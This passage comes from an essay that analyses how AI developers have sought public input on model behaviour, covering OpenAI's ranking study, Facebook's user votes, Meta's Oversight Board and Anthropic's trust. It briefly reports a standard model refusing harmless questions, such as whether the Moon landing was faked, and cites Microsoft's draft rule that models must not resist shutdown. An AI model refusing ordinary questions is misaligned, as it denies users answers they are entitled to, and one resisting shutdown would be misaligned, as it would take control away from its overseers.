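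The models also handled some sensitive questions differently. The standard model refused to answer when the researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked or whether murder should be legal. The public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real and argued against legalizing murder. Two of the researchers had written such questions to bring out differences, so these examples do not show how often ordinary users would notice any.

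None of these tests measured whether the model followed the public's rules. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle. A direct test would take one rule at a time, show people pairs of answers without saying which model wrote which, and ask which answer follows the rule better. If the rule had no effect, they would choose the public's model in at least 60 of 100 pairs only about 3% of the time. With 50 rules, one or two would pass by luck, so organisers would need to repeat the test for those that passed. The original voters would be the best judges, because they know what they meant.

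The researchers published the votes and their analysis code. Anyone can use these to see which rules would change with more groups of voters or a different cut-off, though only Anthropic can train Claude on the new list.

### Asking about examples instead of principles

Agreement in Anthropic's experiment was high partly because the statements were so general. Few people will vote against a statement that AI should be respectful, but they may disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful. Huang and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested showing participants examples of a model's behaviour.

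In a 2025 study, OpenAI collected public input on how its models should behave. Participants saw requests on sensitive subjects, each with four possible answers. One answer came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI had generated the other three to reflect different opinions about the best reply. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 requests and explained the rankings. They did not have to read the Model Spec, the long public document that contains OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. OpenAI had already run pilot studies of about the same size, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

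OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, and told it to rank the answers by the document's rules. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on politics, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement rate is weaker support for OpenAI's rules than it seems. If it counts pairs of answers, random choices would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-5 had learned from data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with people without the Model Spec. OpenAI could check this by running the ranker again without the document. If agreement stayed near 80%, it would be mostly due to GPT-5 rather than the Model Spec. It would also help to know how often participants agreed with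 one another, because no single set of rules can match people who want opposite things.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI system looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI system then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method could handle far more responses. A company that uses the automated method should test each proposal on requests that were not used to produce it, because a change chosen to fit one set of answers will look good on that set.

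Staff then decided which proposals to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports three of the outcomes:

- OpenAI accepted a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the subject.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because someone could use this to target individuals on a large scale.
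- It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which participants also supported, until it had done more research and product development.

OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political content is sound. A participant who sees one persuasive message cannot easily judge what would happen if a campaign sent a different one to every voter. The study did not ask people to weigh such effects, or to consider children's safety when they ranked sexual material. But OpenAI could have reduced this limitation by explaining the risks and asking again. It also did not show participants the final proposals, so it cannot be sure that it understood what they wanted.

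In October 2025, seven weeks after publishing the study, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults, though the timing does not show that the study influenced the company. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes criticism of the decision from the investor Mark Cuban and a campaign group against sexual exploitation. Such a study could be useful in cases like this because without one a company hears mainly from people who complain.

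OpenAI measured how well its written rules matched people's preferences, but the study did not test whether changing the rules made its models behave differently. A follow-up could show new participants unlabelled answers from before and after the update and ask which they prefer. The link between participants' opinions and model behaviour is even less clear for Meta's forums. Meta says that its teams use the findings to "inform product and policy decisions", and a Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how best to bring such input into its system. Neither statement identifies a model that changed as a result. None of these exercises obliged the company running it to follow what participants said.

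### Commenting on a finished draft

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September 2026 and invited comments for six weeks. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company consulted experts and held focus groups with members of the public while preparing the code. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that under the draft, Microsoft's models must not assist cyberattacks or resist being shut down, and users cannot override these limits. Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and to use it in developing models from 2027.

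An open consultation costs little and lets anyone point out a mistake, but it measures public opinion poorly because respondents select themselves and usually have strong views or a professional interest. A thousand comments against a rule could come from a well-organised minority. The draft also determines what people discuss. In it, Microsoft states that AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve rights, so commenters who object have to argue against a position the company has already taken. Participants in Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, could bring up whatever they liked. Microsoft could make up for some of this by also putting the disputed passages to a representative sample and by publishing its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main suggestions.

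It is unclear what public input, if any, went into the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. The 2023 method would not suit that document well. The earlier constitution listed short principles, but the new one explains at length why Claude should act in certain ways, so organisers could not simply replace its sentences with the winners of a vote. OpenAI's method would suit it better, because people could judge answers to particular requests without reading the constitution. Anthropic could then reconsider the passages that led to answers most participants disliked.

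## Giving participants power over a developer's decisions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked the public how their models should behave, but none of them promised to follow the answers. A company can go further by committing to reply publicly to participants' proposals, to let them veto a change, or to carry out a decision they make.

Most rankings of how much power participants have go back to the "ladder of citizen participation" that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969 for city planning. It has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) placed on this ladder the methods that people in the AI industry had mentioned to them, with citizens' juries near the top and surveys at the bottom. But a method's rung doesn't determine how much power participants get, because a company can ignore a jury's report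 or promise to follow a survey's results. A citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to resemble the population, could have any degree of power, depending on what the company promised before the assembly met.

| Degree of power | What the company has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing | Nothing further | OpenAI's 2025 study; Microsoft's consultation on its draft code |
| A reply | Answer publicly | The recommendations of Meta's Oversight Board |
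| A veto | Drop a change that participants reject | Facebook's user votes, if enough people voted |
| The decision | Carry out what participants choose | The Oversight Board's rulings on single posts; the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects |

The table does not rank the decisions by importance. For example, the Oversight Board has complete power over a post, but each decision covers only one post.

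### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009, Facebook gave itself the right to use people's information for advertising indefinitely after they had left the site. After protests, it withdrew the change and offered users a say in its rules. *A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, describes how this worked. Facebook published each draft and invited comments. If more than 7,000 came in, it held a seven-day vote. The result was binding if more than 30% of active users took part, and otherwise only advisory.

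Facebook published twelve drafts between 2009 and 2012. The first went straight to a vote, and two of the others attracted enough comments to trigger one.

| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | About 60 million | 0.32% | 74% for the new rules | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | Over 270 million | 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old rules | Adopted the new ones |
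| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 318 million | 0.06% | 88% for keeping the old rules | Adopted the new ones, which ended the votes |

Facebook therefore followed the one result that agreed with its proposal and overrode the other two. This broke no promise, because Facebook had announced the threshold beforehand. It had considered lowering the threshold in 2009, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, but it was still 30% three years later, when the site had more than four times as many users.

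The Oxford Internet Institute's *your voice your vote* called the June 2012 vote a farce and argued that Facebook had designed it to miss the threshold. A simpler explanation for the low turnout in 2009 is that the company overestimated people's interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) pointed out that the old and new rules were so similar that finding the differences took about an hour. The criticism is much stronger for the later votes, because by 2012 Facebook knew how few people had voted in 2009.

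Many users also said they had not known about the final vote. Engelmann and colleagues found repeated complaints about this in 5,269 comments from around that time. Some people found Facebook's message in a spam folder after voting had closed. Schrage (2012) replied for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote* that it had told users by email and in their news feeds. Better notice would surely have raised turnout, but turnout needed to rise 475-fold.

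A turnout threshold can also reward a change's supporters for not voting. Suppose a site has 1,000 users and a vote is binding only if at least 300 take part. If 280 people vote against a change and 100 vote for it, the change fails. If the 100 supporters don't vote, turnout is 280, so the result is only advisory and the company can go ahead. A company could avoid this by counting only the votes against, so that a change fails if, say, 5% of users reject it.

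The usual reason for a threshold is that a small group of voters may not represent everyone else. That was a fair worry about Facebook's voters, who had chosen to take part and were probably angrier than most users. But Facebook needed nowhere near 318 million votes to address it. A random sample of 1,000 users would have shown users' overall opinion to within about three percentage points, and Facebook could have given those people time and help to understand the documents. This is the main argument for choosing participants by lot.

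The comments seem to have achieved more than the votes. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (June 2012), Schrage said that Facebook had processed more than 150,000 comments since 2009 and had made dozens of substantive changes in response. Even the December draft gained clearer wording on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies. These are Facebook's own claims, and the company chose which changes to make.

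### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2018, Facebook, now Meta, announced an Oversight Board to review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Board took its first cases in October 2020 and has 21 members from around the world. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on those posts. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta has 60 days to respond.

Meta funds the Board through a trust and cannot take back money it has committed, even if it dislikes a ruling. Members serve fixed terms. These protections last only as long as the funding, which covers the Board's work up to 2027.

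The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, states that Meta has kept its promise to honour the Board's binding rulings. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) puts the number of these rulings at more than 200 by July 2026. Both accounts come from the Board or its members, who have an interest in showing that it works. But people whose posts were at stake would probably have noticed if Meta had ignored a ruling.

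It is less clear how many of the Board's recommendations Meta has carried out. The five-year report says Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted "implementation or progress" on 74%, and Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on the Board, write that Meta adopted roughly 75% "either whole or in part". The share fully implemented must therefore be lower, unless Meta has finished nearly everything it started. The Board asks Meta for proof before counting a recommendation as implemented, so its figure is more reliable than a company's own count.

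Some of the changes were substantial. Meta began telling users which rule they had broken and labelling AI-generated images and video. After the Board argued that a protest slogan against Iran's leader was political speech, not a death threat, Meta allowed it, and Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% on the pages and accounts the Board compared. The Board also investigated a programme, revealed by a whistleblower, that gave prominent users extra reviews before Meta removed their posts. Meta admitted to the Board that the programme had suffered from "a lack of governance". But Meta refused other requests, including one to regularly publish data on how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement.

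Meta's Oversight Board cannot stop Meta from changing its rules. In 2025, Meta dropped its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on referring to women as property. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board responded with rulings on individual posts and 17 recommendations. In September 2026, the Board had Meta remove faked videos of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. According to Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026), the Board also found Meta's rules on such videos fundamentally inadequate, but it could only make nine recommendations about them.

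The Board also does not give power to users in general. Users can appeal to it and send comments (it has received more than 11,000), but they do not elect its members. It rules on roughly 40 cases a year, while people post billions of items on Meta's platforms every day.

Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to set up similar bodies. They recommend funding that the company cannot revoke, members it can remove only for good cause, and published reasons for every decision. They also summarize a related criticism of Anthropic by their colleague Nossel, who argues in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the document guiding Claude gives users no rights and has no enforcement mechanism.

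An AI developer would find some of a board's rulings hard to obey. Meta can restore a post in seconds, but a developer told that its model should not have given a certain answer may have to retrain the model, and retraining may only partly fix the problem. Rulings on a company's own decisions would be easier to follow. For example, a board could decide whether to reopen a researcher's suspended account or whether a developer may remove a passage from an outside evaluator's report. Meta's Board has begun similar work on accounts, and *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes its first review of how Meta disables them.

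### Trusts, special shares and seats filled by lot

A company can also share power through its legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Seger and colleagues note that this structure makes it legally easier for directors to put the public benefit ahead of shareholders' interests, but does not require them to involve the public.

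Anthropic has gone further by creating a trust that elects some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, and no financial stake in the company. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust could fill four of the seven board seats as of 7 October 2026. One of those four was vacant, leaving three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive breaks ties, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others in a disagreement.

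A large enough majority of shareholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In October 2026, Anthropic filed plans to sell shares to the public. Its seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

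The trust may still restrain the company, since overruling it would attract attention and need wide agreement. But the trust does not represent the public. Its trustees choose their own successors, and Yoshino and Lemos complained in July 2026 that the trust's governing agreement was secret.

Seger and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which a trust controlled by a committee of ordinary people would hold a "golden share" that can outvote all other shares combined. Stakeholders could elect the committee, or organisers could choose its members by lot. In a milder version, a group chosen by lot would pick directors from a list prepared by elected officials, and two or three of those directors would have to vote as a citizens' assembly or public poll directed. On a board of seven, three such directors would need one more vote for a majority.

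Investors would probably resist a golden share that covered every decision, because a committee with no money at risk could stop any plan. A company could limit the share to a few listed decisions, such as publishing a model's weights or weakening a safeguard. The committee would also need its own advisers, because otherwise the company's staff could control which options it saw, even if it held the final vote.

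### What people inside AI companies report

To find out why AI companies so rarely gave participants any power, Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023. Most interviewees could name ways of involving the public, but few had used them. The most common method was consulting experts about a product. Participants could not make decisions in any of the projects the interviewees described.

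The interviewees gave several reasons:

- Participation takes time and money, and its benefits are hard to measure. One person wanted to do more of it but thought that making language models truthful would take priority.
- Nobody was clearly responsible for it, so it depended on individual enthusiasts, some of whom were burnt out.
- Staff had to justify it by its effect on revenue, even when they cared about fairness.
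- Companies saw little to gain from publishing what they had done, and some regarded their methods as trade secrets.

One person recalled that the team was told to "go back and get a different answer" after a consultation produced an unwelcome result. The same person described colleagues who treated a conversation with a few Black people as proof that the company was being fair.

Twelve interviews cannot show how common such cases are. The researchers sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted were already interested in the subject. This bias strengthens the finding that companies had few projects, since interested employees would probably have known of more if they existed.

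Companies have since run much larger exercises, so cost and inexperience explain less than they did. The timing of public input has improved less. OpenAI asked people to rank answers after it had written its rules, and Microsoft invited comments on a finished draft. Anthropic let the public's statements shape a model's training from the start, but only in an experiment. Promising to follow the results adds almost nothing to the cost of collecting them, but it means giving up control, and a bigger budget for participation doesn't make a company more willing to do that.

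### The charge of participation for show

Critics call it "participation washing" when a company uses public involvement to look accountable. Groves and colleagues summarise two versions of this criticism. Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and argue that projects that claim to centre disadvantaged groups often just use their labour, sometimes without acknowledging it. Birhane and colleagues, who examined projects such as language tools for African languages and Māori, accept that involving a community can make AI fairer but warn that people may help build a product that later harms them.

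Bug bounties and red-teaming contests count as work in Sloane and colleagues' classification of participation. Testers find the flaws that the company wants to hear about but have no say over what it does next. A bounty that pays properly and doesn't claim to offer more than paid work is at least an honest exchange. The charge of participation-washing fits better when a company advertises the public's role but cannot name a decision that changed because of it, as with Meta's forums on AI.

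The best argument against requiring formal power is that advice can work without it. Meta acted on most of the Oversight Board's recommendations although it could have refused them all, and OpenAI clarified its rules on political content after its 2025 study. A binding vote can also be worse than advice. Many participants in OpenAI's study wanted models to write political messages tailored to particular people, and a binding vote for this would have harmed voters outside the study. If companies waited to consult people until they were ready to hand over decisions, most would consult nobody.

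This reply works only if outsiders can check what happened to the advice. The Oversight Board publishes each recommendation and tracks Meta's response, so it can show when Meta listened. A company that wants credit for a consultation could likewise announce beforehand which decision is open and report afterwards what it changed and what it refused.

A separate objection is that nobody can sensibly consult the public about a model with no single use. People can say what they want from a tool that sorts hospital appointments, because they can imagine being the patient. But a general model may draft contracts, tutor children and write software, and each use affects different people. Among the people Groves and colleagues interviewed, those on product teams got clear feedback, while one who had asked members of the public about the benefits and harms of AI models in general found that the discussion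 lacked focus and the company saw no useful result.

Organisers can partly solve this by asking about particular cases, as OpenAI did when it showed people four answers to the same request. Another solution is to consult people where the model is used. A hospital could ask its patients how its chatbot should behave and write their answers into the chatbot's instructions. But the hospital can only adjust what the developer permits, and a patient panel can't decide whether the developer should have released the model at all. Decisions like this affect nearly everyone, so it makes more sense to consult a sample of the whole population than to search for the right users.

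### Leaving with a copy, or changing the law

Facebook's users could accept the new rules or give up their accounts. People who dislike a new version of an open model can also keep the old one or change their copy, without needing a majority vote, a sympathetic board or the developer's permission. For anyone with the skill and hardware to use it, this freedom is worth more than most of the arrangements above. Two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees described open release as a kind of mass participation.

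Having their own copy of a model does not help people harmed by somebody else's copy. The councillor in the faked video needed someone with the power to have it removed. Giving each side its own copy also does not resolve disputes about what everyone should be allowed to do.

Seger and colleagues also doubt that the freedom is very broad, since it mainly helps people who can program. They add that these developers are fairly similar in income, gender and location, and that everyone who downloads a model inherits choices the company made in training it. In their view, the public should also influence the decision to publish the weights.

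They would therefore apply democratic control to companies directly, including through law. Governments could require developers to assess a model's risks or obtain permission before release. They could also make developers pay for harm they should have foreseen. Liability is more flexible, but courts act only after the damage and may struggle to determine who caused it, particularly if a criminal misused the model. Rules that apply before release can prevent irreversible harm, but they cost more to follow, and the industry may shape them to suit itself.

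The strongest argument for law is that a company cannot cancel it. Facebook ended its own votes, and Anthropic's shareholders can amend its trust. When Facebook began to reconsider the votes in 2012, Schrage pointed to a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission that required regular privacy audits, and an audit by Ireland's data protection authority. Facebook could treat its users' two rejections as advisory, but not the regulators' requirements. Elected governments can also bind developers that publish their weights, which a company's own board cannot do.

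Yoshino and Lemos agree that law is necessary but warn that companies will move on to new technology before lawmakers have dealt with the old. Governments also answer only to their own voters, while people everywhere use the same few models. Boards and assemblies can act sooner and include people from many countries, so they may be worth having even where good laws exist.

A law can also create a route for individual complaints. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people can take disputes with social media companies to independent bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Where it could review the post, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, though people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. It handles far more complaints than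 Meta's Oversight Board but has less power over each. Companies must engage with it in good faith, but they don't have to follow its decisions. Lawmakers could give users and researchers the same route to challenge account suspensions by AI developers, and make the rulings binding.
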